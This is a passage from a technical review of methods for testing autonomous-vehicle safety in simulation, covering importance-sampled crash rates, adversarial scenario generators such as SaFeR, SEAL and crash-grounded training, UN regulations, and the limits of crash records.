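The method reduced the number of runs by factors of about 500 and 6,000, while changing fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the ego vehicle. After weighting, the rates of five crash types matched those from natural traffic to within the chosen precision. This is good evidence that the weights work as intended, but the comparison does not test whether p describes real drivers, because both tests used the same p.

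### Dense reinforcement learning

The 2021 method calculates crash probabilities for simple situations, such as car-following, and combines them to approximate the probabilities for more complicated situations. A neural network could learn when to attack over a longer drive, but almost none of its experience contains a crash, a problem known as the curse of rarity. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) addresses this problem.

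Dense reinforcement learning removes the non-critical states from the training data and joins the remaining ones together. Suppose a ten-minute drive has 600 one-second steps, three of them critical, and ends in a crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to identify which of the 600 decisions mattered, while the dense version trains on only the three critical steps. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for autonomous vehicles, says the method drops long stretches of responsible driving but keeps moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light.

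Dropping these states loses nothing, because the background vehicles drive naturally there whatever the network outputs. Since the output can't affect the outcome, the true gradient from those states is zero and they add only noise. Liu and Feng's theorem assumes this, and the design of the environment makes it true here.

Feng, Sun and colleagues reported that testing vehicles in the trained environment is 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as testing them in natural traffic. They also tested a real car running Autoware on a motorway track and an urban track. The background vehicles were simulated, and the car received their positions as though they were on the track with it.

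The speed-up depends on recognising critical moments. Suppose the ego vehicle has a software fault that causes one crash per million miles, in situations the stand-in rates as safe. The background vehicles behave naturally there, so the fault appears only at its natural rate, and a 10,000-mile test has a 1% chance of revealing it. If the fault causes half of all crashes, 99% of such tests will miss it and estimate about half the true crash rate. The method is still unbiased, but a single test can be misleading, as with the q that missed the tight cut-in.

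### Urban crash rates in 2025 and 2026

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to city driving in a simulated copy of Mcity, with six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The background vehicles follow standard driving rules that would never produce a crash, so the researchers added a model of human error. At every step, each driver has a small chance of overlooking other vehicles, traffic lights or signs for a while.

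To speed up testing, the simulator multiplies the probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, up to a limit of 0.1 at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. An error at an intersection that would naturally cause a collision once in 100,000 opportunities then causes one in 3% of them. The limits stop intersection crashes, the most common kind, from crowding out the others.

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in 936 hours of simulation. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, or one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also revealed that Autoware sometimes replanned its path and then got stuck when another car edged into a small roundabout. Its developers later fixed this bug. Autoware also failed to slow down for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way.

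Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of other vehicles, so the estimated crash rate leaves out crashes caused by faulty perception. They also excluded laps in which the simulation or the car behaved abnormally, for instance by getting stuck. The human rate comes from crash records, which probably omit many minor contacts that a simulator counts. None of these factors is likely to account for a thousandfold difference between the two rates.

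Autoware crashes so often that, by the formula above, about 14,000 miles of ordinary simulation would give its crash rate to within 30%, so testers could check the weighted estimate directly. For a vehicle as safe as a human driver, the same check would take about 14 million miles. The motorway experiments compared the two methods at that level of safety, but with much simpler driving systems.

On the real track, a car running Autoware had several virtual crashes, including one with a simulated vehicle that ran a red light. Liu and colleagues present these laps as a demonstration and give no crash rate for them.

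*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same crash rate and a separate test of 14 driving skills, six of which Autoware passed. In the cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, Autoware hit the pedestrian 79% of the time. The researchers chose the cases by difficulty and used more of the hard ones, so this percentage shows what the car cannot do but is not the probability of a collision on the road. The weighted test estimates how often such failures lead to a crash.

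### The weights are only as good as p

Importance sampling corrects for the tester's choice of q but not for errors in p. These errors are a serious problem because p is least certain for the rare behaviour that causes most crashes. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities are meaningful only if we can estimate how people drive.

In the 2021 motorway study, Feng and colleagues calculated p by counting how often drivers made each manoeuvre in each situation. A manoeuvre missing from the recordings therefore has a probability of zero, and the environment can never produce it, however plausible it is. The recordings contained about 14,000 lane changes. A sample of that size has a 37% chance of missing a type of lane change that makes up one in 14,000.

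Their simulated drivers also never brake harder than 4 m/s². *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), which tests a cruise-control example, treats 8 m/s² as typical hard braking. The motorway tests therefore left out emergency stops by the car ahead. Feng and colleagues checked their simulated traffic by comparing speeds and gaps with the recordings over about 20,000 kilometres, which is evidence about common behaviour but not about rare behaviour.

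The main reply is to calibrate p against crash records. Liu and colleagues adjusted the probabilities of human error until simulated traffic matched five years of Michigan data. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, and a similar mix of crash types and locations. This is an improvement on a model that has never been compared with crashes, but the match is partly a result of the fitting, so it is weak evidence that the model would predict crashes it was not fitted to.

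Matching the human crash rate also does not determine how often drivers make dangerous errors. Suppose drivers make one such error every 1,000 miles and 0.3% of these errors end in a crash, which gives three crashes per million miles. One error every 10,000 miles, with 3% ending in a crash, gives the same rate, so crash records alone cannot be used to distinguish the two cases. If an autonomous vehicle fails to avoid a crash after 10% of the errors it meets, it would crash 100 times per million miles in the first case and 10 times in the second.

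Recorded near misses can provide an independent check on p because they show how often drivers make errors that others manage to avoid. They are also much more common than crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* puts the probability of a crash at any one time step between one in a billion and one in a million, so even very large datasets give noisy estimates. It recommends adding simulated near misses to reduce the noise, but these depend on the traffic model and so can't check p independently.

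Another reply is to find a better mathematical form for the tail, such as the shifted power law of Chen and colleagues. They did not tune it to match crash statistics, so the rough agreement between its simulated crash rate and those statistics is a stronger test of the tail than a fitted match would be. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Feng's group at Tsinghua University, instead generates scenarios starting from human crashes.

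Testers can also measure how much uncertainty in p affects the estimated crash rate. If they keep the simulated runs, they can replace p with another plausible distribution and recalculate the weights without new simulations. In the four-trajectory example, an error in the frequency of tight cut-ins changed the crash rate nearly fivefold. A range of estimates would therefore be more informative than the 3% standard error, which covers only sampling randomness.

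A comparison between two versions of a driving system can still rank them correctly despite some errors in p. If both versions crash only in tight cut-ins, overstating the frequency of cut-ins multiplies both crash rates by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. If one version crashes in cut-ins and the other at intersections, the same error could reverse the ranking.

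## SaFeR and written specifications: ruling out invalid tests

An estimated crash rate depends on how often drivers do rare things, which recordings measure least reliably. A developer who only wants to find failures doesn't need those frequencies and can instead write down the conditions a valid test must meet, for example that the other car obeys the laws of physics and that the ego vehicle has some way to avoid the crash. Any scenario that meets these conditions is valid, however unlikely. In the four-trajectory example, the tight cut-in would be valid if the ego vehicle could still brake in time, whether real drivers do it once in 100 encounters or once in 100,000, while the near-impossible swerve would be ruled out.

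### SaFeR's motion tokens

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines a condition of this kind with a limit on likelihood. Twice a second, its traffic model gives each vehicle a motion token, a pair of values for acceleration and turning rate. Each value has 63 possible settings, so there are 3,969 tokens. A neural network trained on Waymo recordings gives every token a probability, and a bicycle model converts the chosen token into the vehicle's next position.

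SaFeR chooses the adversary's token in two steps. It keeps the 20 tokens with the highest probabilities, then picks the one with the lowest loss:

- the distance between the adversary and the ego vehicle after the move, if the ego vehicle could still avoid a crash
- V + 50, if it could not

V is a learned estimate of how far the situation is from being avoidable. Adding 50 places tokens that make a crash unavoidable behind all the others. If all 20 tokens make a crash unavoidable, SaFeR still has to choose one, so the condition strongly favors avoidable situations but doesn't guarantee them.

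The limit of 20 applies to each half-second separately, so the adversary can build a very rare manoeuvre from moves that are each only fairly unlikely. An eight-second scenario involves 16 token choices. If each chosen token has a probability of 1%, their joint probability is 10⁻³², compared with 10⁻¹⁶ if each has a probability of 10%.

### Estimating which crashes are avoidable

The avoidability condition uses the largest feasible region, the set of all situations from which some way of driving would prevent a crash. For a situation s,

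V(s) = min over driving policies of [max over future times of h]

Here h is −1 while the vehicles are more than 0.3 metres apart and 16 when they are closer. If V is zero or less, at least one policy keeps them apart.

Nobody can try every policy, so Cui and colleagues train a network to estimate V from 300,000 simulated interactions. The training loss moves the estimate towards the value of the safest actions in the data, but not all the way to it. Suppose every action recorded in a situation is either safe, with a value of −1, or leads to a crash, with a value of 16. With the published settings, the estimate falls to zero only if at least 80% of the actions are safe, although a single safe action would satisfy the definition. Filtering tests with such an estimate would reject some avoidable crashes.

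The definition itself errs in the other direction by admitting crashes that no human driver could prevent, because it assumes ideal driving with no reaction time.

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024) introduced this use of the feasible region in *FREA*. They trained an adversary by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacking while the ego vehicle was inside the region and for letting the ego vehicle recover when it was outside. At simulated intersections in one virtual town, the ego vehicle collided in 5.0% of runs, compared with 37.5% for an adversary trained without the constraint. The measured share of infeasible situations fell much less, from 35.6% to 31.1%. Because collisions were so rare, the ego vehicle probably escaped from many situations that the network had classed as inescapable, which suggests the estimate was too strict. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the learned region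 changes with the training settings and that their adversary tends to break traffic rules.

### SaFeR's results

Cui and colleagues tested five methods on 1,000 Waymo scenes. They measured collisions with a replayed ego vehicle, then let Diffusion Planner, a learned driving system, try to avoid the crash. The last two columns compare the adversary's speeds and accelerations with recorded ones, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. Lower values mean more realistic driving.

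| Method | Collisions | Solved by Diffusion Planner | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% | 0.259 | 0.614 |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% | 0.213 | 0.566 |
| Safe-Sim | 61.6% | 54.9% | 0.197 | 0.508 |
| Adv-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% | 0.251 | 0.603 |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |

Adv-BMT, which generates traffic backwards from a crash, caused the most collisions, but Diffusion Planner solved fewer than a third of its scenarios. On nuPlan, SaFeR's collision rate was 75.7% and its solution rate 80.1%, again the highest of the five.

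The test may favour SaFeR, because Diffusion Planner was one of the two driving systems that supplied data for the feasibility network. The solution rate also doesn't separate impossible scenarios from poor driving. When the planner avoids a crash, that proves the crash was avoidable, but when it fails, either could be the cause. A solution rate of 100% would mean that the tests had found no weakness in Diffusion Planner, though they could still expose weaknesses in other systems.

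Changing one part of SaFeR at a time shows what each condition contributes:

| Version | Collisions | Solved | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, 20 tokens | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| No avoidability condition | 82.7% | 52.7% | 0.187 | 0.501 |
| 10 tokens | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 50 tokens | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 tokens | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 | 0.796 |

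Without the avoidability condition, the solution rate fell by 34 percentage points, while the adversary's accelerations stayed almost as realistic. This supports Mei and colleagues' point that a realistic adversary can still make a crash unavoidable. Widening the choice to 100 tokens made the driving much less realistic, but Diffusion Planner still solved 80% of the scenarios. The limit on likelihood therefore mainly controls realism, and the avoidability condition mainly controls solvability.

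Another test replaced differential attention, which filters out irrelevant vehicles and parts of the map when the network predicts a token. Without it, the solution rate fell to 72.0% and the speed divergence rose to 0.205, so the quality of the underlying traffic model matters too.

### Writing a test in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use it to define whole scenarios. Part of their specification for a car that brakes ahead of the ego vehicle is

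F[0.8, 2] G[0, 1] (acceleration < −3.5 m/s²)

F means "at some time in this interval" and G means "throughout this interval", so the car must start braking harder than 3.5 m/s² between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scenario and keep braking that hard for one second.

The language also gives each condition a margin. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² for the whole second, the margin is 0.5. If it eases to 3 m/s² at any point, the margin is −0.5 and the condition fails, because G takes the smallest margin in its interval, whereas F takes the largest. A computer can adjust a trajectory to raise the margin, then use the same formula to check the result.

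The system works in five steps:

1. A language model drafts a specification from a description in ordinary English. A program checks the draft and returns any errors, for up to three rounds of repair.
2. A diffusion model generates five seconds of ordinary traffic.
3. The solver changes the attacker's motion as little as possible until it threatens an ego vehicle that does not react.
4. With the attack fixed, the solver changes the ego vehicle's motion as little as possible until it avoids the crash.
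5. A monitor accepts the scenario only if every condition holds.

The size of a change is the squared shift in position plus the squared change in speed, averaged over time. The solver minimises this together with penalties for unmet conditions, so it finds a small change, but not necessarily the smallest.

In step 4, the ego vehicle keeps its original motion until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable. STRIVE's solution check allowed the ego vehicle to respond before the attack became observable.

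Zeng and colleagues first tried to steer the diffusion model while it removed noise, but each new step pulled the vehicles back towards ordinary driving. They now edit the finished sample, as RiskFlow does, so realism depends on physical limits and on keeping the change small. On nuScenes, the attackers' accelerations were about twice as far from recorded driving as in the unedited samples.

### Valid scenarios compared with a weighted objective

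The main comparison used cut-ins and braking lead vehicles to test the specifications against a hand-written weighted sum of danger, safety and smoothness. The researchers had fixed the specifications' settings during development, while the sum's weights were tuned separately for each kind of scenario. Checks that shared no code with the specifications counted a scenario as valid if the threat was real, the generated ego vehicle avoided it, and the attacker stayed on the road without hitting anyone else.

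| Scenario | Weighted sum | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in, CommonRoad | 38% | 52% |
| Braking, CommonRoad | 62% | 90% |
| Cut-in, nuScenes | 63% | 69% |
| Braking, nuScenes | 67% | 73% |
| All 400 attempts | 57% | 71% |

The overall gain in the valid-scenario rate was 0.14, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.18. Most of it came from CommonRoad.

The rule about which vehicles could be adjusted mattered most. When Zeng and colleagues also allowed changes to the attacker's motion to meet the ego vehicle's safety conditions, the share of valid tests fell from 71% to 1%, because the easiest way to keep the ego vehicle safe was to cancel the attack.

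The valid scenarios were also mild. In all 284, braking in its lane after the delay was enough for the ego vehicle to avoid the crash, and none needed more than 2.0 m/s². This is because making the smallest change tends to produce the gentlest attack that still meets the specification. Adding a condition on severity raised the median braking required in the nuScenes braking scenarios from 0.5 to 2.0 m/s², but reduced the number of valid scenarios from 73 to 64 out of 100.

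Tests in which a collision is avoidable can still expose poor driving. Flow Planner, another learned driving system, failed 17% of the time in 100 valid nuScenes scenarios, compared with 2% in the same scenes before the attack. It failed 42% of the time in the more severe braking scenarios.

Specifying how the ego vehicle should respond to an attack improved training more than adding the attacks alone. Adding the generated scenarios to Diffusion Planner's training data reduced its failure rate in critical scenarios from 36.8% to 34.0%. Requiring the ego vehicle in those scenarios to keep a gap of 1.5 seconds reduced it further, to 26.7%, though the planner made slightly less progress in ordinary traffic.

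Specifications drafted by language models were much less reliable than the prepared ones. Six models produced valid scenarios in 152 of 698 attempts, compared with 100 of 698 when they wrote optimisation code. In the comparison that Zeng and colleagues had fixed in advance, specifications had an advantage of only 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most failures came from conditions that the solver could not satisfy, such as requiring a turning car to stay within the ego vehicle's road.

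### Counting coverage by crash type

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration divides crashes into 37 pre-crash types, such as "lead vehicle stopped", and gives each type's share of all crashes. Such a list defines full coverage before testing begins, so developers can count the types they have tested, weight them by frequency and see which are missing. The coverage measure in the diffusion-sampling experiments, by contrast, required a large set of known failures.

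Zeng and colleagues tried 16 types with drafted specifications and produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of them. The last two rows below follow from their results for each type.

| Pre-crash types | Number | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Involve another road user | 23 | 71.3% |
| Possible with the available data | 16 | 57.8% |
| At least one valid scenario | 11 | 46.9% |
| More than one valid scenario | 7 | 35.2% |
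| Valid scenarios from more than one original scene | 3 | 14.6% |

The count therefore depends heavily on how many examples a type needs. One valid scenario shows that the system can express a type, but is little evidence of the range of speeds, distances and road layouts it can produce within that type. The list did reveal clear gaps in coverage. All 24 attempts failed for vehicles crossing straight over a junction without traffic lights, a type that accounts for 4.4% of crashes.

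A list can also omit behaviour that nobody foresaw. The crash types describe how human drivers crash, and an automated vehicle may fail in other ways. Autoware's tendency to get stuck at a small roundabout, for example, would not appear on a list of crashes. The conditions are limited in the same way, because if an attacker must stay on the road, the tests will never include a driver who mounts the pavement. The count also doesn't cover combinations. Every evaluated scenario had a single attacker, and when Zeng and colleagues tried adding a car to block the ego vehicle's escape during a cut-in, only one of ten cases worked.

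A search that does not start from a list can find such cases. For example, STRIVE made several cars cause a crash together. Developers can use the list as a minimum and record any failure that fits none of its types. If many such failures appear, the list needs new entries.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Ruling out unavoidable crashes makes it easier to attribute a failure to the driving system, but it also removes situations in which good driving can reduce injuries. Suppose an obstacle appears 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s. Even if the car brakes immediately at 7 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 13.8 m/s. If it starts braking half a second later, it hits at 18.2 m/s. A test that records only whether a crash happened would not distinguish the two responses, although braking earlier reduces the car's kinetic energy at impact by 42%.

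Developers can keep such scenarios in a separate set and score them by impact speed. They may also be useful for training. The argument that a policy learns nothing from unavoidable crashes assumes that every crash carries the same penalty, as in ADV-0. If the penalty grew with impact speed, the policy would be penalized less for braking early.

### The UN standard for preventable crashes

UN Regulation 157, the 2021 rules for automated lane keeping, makes a similar division. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation provides two models of a human driver for three types of motorway event. The automated system must avoid any crash the model driver could have prevented, but can only be expected to make other crashes less severe.

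This standard differs from the largest feasible region because a human driver needs time to react. Suppose a car cuts in 15 metres ahead while travelling 10 m/s slower than the ego vehicle. The braking needed to avoid a crash depends on the delay:

| Delay before braking | Remaining gap | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 0.6 s | 9 m | 5.6 m/s² |
| 1 s | 5 m | 10 m/s² |

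If the car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the crash is preventable with a delay of 0.6 seconds but not 1 second. A test that assumes no delay may still help find weaknesses, but failing it does not show that a system drives worse than a competent person.

The newer global rules for driverless vehicles still compare them with human drivers but give manufacturers more choice of method. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the rules as UN Regulation 185. According to UN News, automated systems must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* uses the "competent and careful" driver as a general point of comparison. Manufacturers may use a model driver, a set of required behaviours or a combination, and must explain their choice. A GlobalAutoRegs record shows officials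 were still revising the guidance in September 2026.

Regulation 157 remains alongside the new rules, and the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists a further amendment to it for the same June session that adopted them. But Regulation 157's short list of events suits motorway lane keeping better than driving in general. GlobalAutoRegs reports from a March 2026 meeting that the drafts of the new rules relied less on pass/fail tests than on monitoring after deployment and a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. Monitoring can reveal behaviour that no list anticipated, but only after the vehicle has met it on the road.

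## Crash records: training on real danger

Police reports, investigations and cameras document some of the crashes human drivers have had, so developers can study dangers their own vehicles have not yet met. They can use these records to correct a traffic model that learned mostly from ordinary driving, so that its adversaries make the kinds of mistakes that lead to real crashes.

Written crash records are easy to obtain, but someone has to turn them into trajectories. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a project that recreated 18 concrete scenarios from text. *TRACE* (2026) automates the process by extracting details from US crash reports and rebuilding the road from online maps. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which uses crash-type statistics to choose a dangerous interaction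 and then guides a diffusion model towards it. Researchers are also starting to test driving planners in simulated worlds based on accidents, as in *CrashDojo* (2026).

Video shows how road users moved before the impact, which a written report may not. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) used surveillance footage of crashes to choose adversaries, a method they call Real-world Crash Grounding (*RCG*).

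### SEAL, the predecessor

Real-world Crash Grounding builds on SEAL, a 2024 system by several of the same researchers. Like CAT, SEAL chooses among 32 trajectories from DenseTNT. A neural network predicts two scores for each one:

closeness = exp(−d/8)

deviation = 1 − exp(−D/8)

Here d is the smallest distance in metres between the adversary and the ego vehicle. D is the distance between the ego vehicle's new and earlier positions, added up over all time steps. SEAL selects the candidate with the highest sum of the two scores, so an adversary can score well by making the ego vehicle swerve without hitting it.

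The deviation score rises very quickly, so a small correction scores almost the same as an emergency swerve. If the ego vehicle's position changes by an average of half a metre over 80 steps, D is 40 metres and the score is already 0.993.

SEAL's adversary can also react. It follows the selected trajectory until shortly before the expected moment of greatest danger, then switches to a policy that chooses a new driving skill every second. According to *SEAL*, these skills come from simulated runs that ended in a collision or near miss. The cars in those runs followed the Intelligent Driver Model, so SEAL learned its skills from rule-based cars rather than human crashes.

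### Turning crash videos into trajectories

Stoler and colleagues started with about 1,000 surveillance videos from TADS, a dataset for detecting road accidents. They used existing vision models to find and track the road users, estimate their distance from the camera and place a three-dimensional box around each one. They then smoothed the boxes' movements over time.

They discarded videos with poor tracking, unavoidable collisions or too little footage before the crash, and favoured those in which road users reacted subtly. This left about 144 crashes and 385 trajectories. They labelled each manoeuvre by how it affected the danger, and some road users received more than one label.

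| Effect on the danger | No manoeuvre | Braked | Swerved | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced it (safe) | – | 142 | 86 | 6 |
| Little effect (neutral) | 40 | 7 | 5 | – |
| Increased it (unsafe) | 83 | 14 | 20 | – |

In 71% of the unsafe cases, the road user did nothing when a reaction was needed. More than half of all labels describe someone making the situation safer, usually by braking. Real crashes therefore look quite different from an attack in which one car steers towards another without trying to avoid a collision. The exact percentages are less informative because the researchers chose videos with visible reactions.

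### Learning what unsafe behaviour looks like

Stoler and colleagues had only 385 trajectories, too few to train a large model on crashes alone. They first trained a network on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to summarise each road user's behaviour and the movements of those nearby as a list of numbers. The network does not use a map because the videos have no reliable one.

A set of rules labels the Waymo trajectories by comparing two danger scores:

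change in danger = score for what the road user did − score if it had kept its speed and lane

A large negative change counts as safe, a large positive change as unsafe and anything in between as neutral. For example, a driver who brakes behind a stopped car is usually labelled safe, since continuing would have been worse. Stoler and colleagues set the threshold so that the three classes were roughly equal in size. About a third of the recorded behaviour is therefore labelled unsafe, although much of it must be fairly ordinary driving.

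Contrastive learning then pulls behaviours from the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Each behaviour i becomes a vector vᵢ of 16 numbers with length 1. Part of the loss for that behaviour is the average, over all behaviours j of the same class, of

−log [exp(vᵢ · vⱼ / 0.05) / Σₖ exp(vᵢ · vₖ / 0.05)]

The sum covers all behaviours k in the training batch. The product vᵢ · vⱼ is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so the loss falls as vectors in the same class move closer together. A second part of the loss pulls each vector towards the centre of its class.

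Finally, Stoler and colleagues tuned the representation on the crash trajectories. Retraining the whole network caused it to memorise them, so they froze it and trained only a small correction:

v = normalise(Wz + BAz)

Here z is the network's original summary of 256 numbers, W is the frozen conversion to 16 numbers, and A and B are the new matrices, which together contain 4,352 adjustable values. B starts at zero, so the representation stays unchanged until training on the crashes begins.

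### Choosing an adversary

Real-world Crash Grounding replaces the scoring rule in CAT or SEAL with this procedure:

1. DenseTNT proposes 32 trajectories for the adversary.
2. The system keeps the six that come closest, on average, to the ego vehicle's recent trajectories.
3. It inserts each of the six into those earlier runs and computes its representation.
4. It selects the one with the smallest average distance to its nearest "unsafe" examples, using 8 neighbours with SEAL and 15 with CAT.

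The unsafe examples come from the recorded scenes that the system alters, which Stoler and colleagues call base scenarios. This implies that the system compares candidates to risky behaviour in the Waymo recordings, not to the crashes themselves. The crash videos affect the choice by changing which behaviours count as similar.

Crash grounding made the attacks milder. Averaged over all the driving policies tested, the share of scenarios in which the ego vehicle reached its destination rose from 32.1% to 39.2% for CAT and from 33.2% to 39.1% for SEAL. There were also more near misses and glancing impacts, and fewer collisions in which one car drove straight into another.

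Stoler and colleagues did not penalise adversaries for leaving the road, because vehicles often do so in real crashes. SaFeR and the written specifications take the opposite approach. To measure realism, Stoler and colleagues compared the adversaries' accelerations with those in the original recordings. With crash grounding, the distance between SEAL's accelerations and the recorded ones fell from 0.160 to 0.117. But the recordings show ordinary driving, so the smaller distance is not evidence that the attacks resemble crashes.

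### Effects on trained driving policies

Stoler and colleagues trained policies on 400 Waymo scenes and tested them in seven settings: ordinary recordings, harder recordings and five kinds of generated attack. The table shows average results across the seven settings, with four training runs per method. GOOSE is an earlier system that uses reinforcement learning to alter the adversary's recorded path.

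| Adversaries used in training | Left the road | Crashed | Reached destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| GOOSE | 30.9% | 37.9% | 31.2% |
| CAT | 34.7% | 28.5% | 36.8% |
| CAT with crash grounding | 31.0% | 28.6% | 40.4% |
| SEAL | 28.9% | 31.3% | 39.8% |
| SEAL with crash grounding | 26.5% | 30.7% | 42.8% |

Stoler and colleagues report an average relative improvement in success of 9.2%, or about 3 percentage points. Crash rates hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from policies leaving the road less often, probably because milder adversaries do not teach a policy to overreact. In one example, a policy trained with SEAL alone swerved away from a merging car and hit another vehicle, while the policy trained with crash grounding avoided both.

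The benefit was smaller in real traffic. In ordinary recordings, success rose from 50.5% to 52.2% with CAT and from 54.5% to 55.5% with SEAL. In the harder recordings, it rose from 29.5% to 33.2% with CAT and stayed at 36.5% with SEAL. The standard deviations between runs were 3 to 11 percentage points, so chance could explain all these differences.

SEAL's own results show how unstable such comparisons can be. In the five settings that both papers used, SEAL's average lead over CAT was 9.8 percentage points in the first paper and 3.6 in the second. The first paper reports the median of four runs and the second the mean, which may explain much of the difference.

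Stoler and colleagues also isolated the effect of the crash videos. They used SEAL's adversary to train policies with a representation learned only from Waymo recordings. These policies succeeded in 38.4% of tests, slightly less often than with SEAL's original scoring rule. Adding the crash videos raised the success rate to 42.8%. The share of runs that left the road fell from 30.9% to 26.5%, but the crash rate stayed at 30.7%.

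The representation itself separates the classes poorly. A simple classifier that used it to predict whether Waymo behaviour was safe, neutral or unsafe was right 46.5% of the time before tuning on crashes and 46.8% afterwards. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

### The conditional flow-VAE

Gong and colleagues combine Waabi's small set of real dangerous clips with roughly 10,000 simulated ones. The real clips show abrupt cut-ins and hard braking but no collisions, so the model learns from dangers that drivers avoided, whereas Real-world Crash Grounding uses those that ended in a crash.

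The general traffic model is a variational autoencoder, like STRIVE's. The flow model, which steers it, learns to move latent vectors from ordinary to dangerous driving while the autoencoder stays frozen.

For each dangerous clip, training uses two vectors. Z₀ comes from the prior network, which sees only the map and past movements, and Z₁ comes from the encoder, which also sees the dangerous future. The points on the straight line between them are

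Zₜ = (1 − t) · Z₀ + t · Z₁, with t from 0 to 1

The flow model v learns the direction of travel by minimising the average of

‖(Z₁ − Z₀) − v(Zₜ, t)‖²

If one of the numbers is 0.2 in Z₀ and 1.8 in Z₁, the target direction for that number is 1.6, and the halfway point is 1.0. To generate a scenario, the system starts from an ordinary latent vector and follows the learned directions in small steps, and the decoder turns the result into trajectories. The system doesn't search for a crash or need anyone to select an attacker.

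Users can stop the movement early to get a milder scenario. They can also request a difficulty level, because the flow model is trained with a label for each clip based on the clip's movements and time to collision. With the "nominal" label, 28.1% of scenarios contained a near miss, compared with 50.0% for the most challenging label.

### Realism and the two data sources

Gong and colleagues measure realism in three ways. They calculate the distance between the generated and recorded trajectories, compare the distributions of speed, acceleration and jerk, and count collisions, which should be rare because the real clips contain none. All three systems below use the same autoencoder, and the test uses the held-back real clips.

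| System | Near misses | Road users in a collision | Position error | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 22.9% | 0.7% | 5.71 | 0.101 |
| STRIVE | 30.2% | 7.0% | 7.22 | 0.151 |
| Conditional flow-VAE | 45.8% | 1.6% | 6.51 | 0.131 |

The flow-VAE produced twice as many near misses as the autoencoder alone, with a moderate loss of realism. It also did better than STRIVE on all four measures, though STRIVE is designed to cause collisions, which the test counts as errors. The percentages are consistent with 96 test scenarios, in which case the flow-VAE would have produced 44 near misses and STRIVE 29.

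The flow-VAE's reported near-miss rate of 45.8% does not fit its median shortest time to collision of 2.19 seconds. The limit for a near miss is 3 seconds, so at least half of its scenarios should count as near misses. The percentage may exclude scenarios with collisions.

Changing the mixture of dangerous clips shows what each source contributes to realism:

| Share of real clips | Position error | Acceleration divergence |
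|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.98 | 0.166 |
| 20% | 7.49 | 0.139 |
| 40% | 7.19 | 0.146 |
| 60% | 7.31 | 0.136 |
| 100% | 8.28 | 0.152 |

Training on simulated clips alone produced the accelerations furthest from the recordings, probably because a script controlled the car that caused the danger. Adding real clips reduced this error. Training on real clips alone produced the highest position error, which is again consistent with too few examples. The mixtures of real and simulated clips that gave the most realistic results also produced the most near misses.

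The scripted cars only cut in or brake hard, and Gong and colleagues found their real clips by looking for similar events. The test therefore cannot show whether the model would produce other dangers, such as a driver running a red light. Gong and colleagues also did not train a driving policy on the scenarios, so the effect on safety is unknown.

### Errors and biases in crash records

Reconstructing movement from a single camera is imprecise. If each estimated position had an independent error of half a metre, a speed calculated from two frames a tenth of a second apart would typically be wrong by about 7 metres per second. Smoothing reduces the error but also flattens sudden braking and swerving, the movements that matter most in a crash. Stoler and colleagues call their trajectories approximate and do not estimate the size of the errors.

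Video selection introduces another bias. Surveillance cameras cover only some roads, and the filtering removed about 86% of the footage. Videos with poor tracking may well include many crashes in rain or darkness, so a representation tuned on the rest could fail to capture how people drive in those conditions.

Official records omit many minor collisions, which makes serious crashes look more common than they are. Suppose one crash in ten is serious, and people report 90% of serious crashes but only 30% of minor ones. Serious crashes would then make up 25% of the records. This bias matters more for CrashSim, which aims to reproduce the real distribution of crash types, than for Real-world Crash Grounding, which uses crashes as examples of behaviour and does not estimate how often they happen.

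Crashes between human drivers may also differ from those involving autonomous vehicles. An attentive driving system could easily avoid a crash that happened because both drivers were distracted. But it might cause crashes that human drivers rarely have, for instance by stopping for a harmless object when the driver behind expects it to continue. *KG-ASG* (2026) cites research that compares the two kinds of crash.

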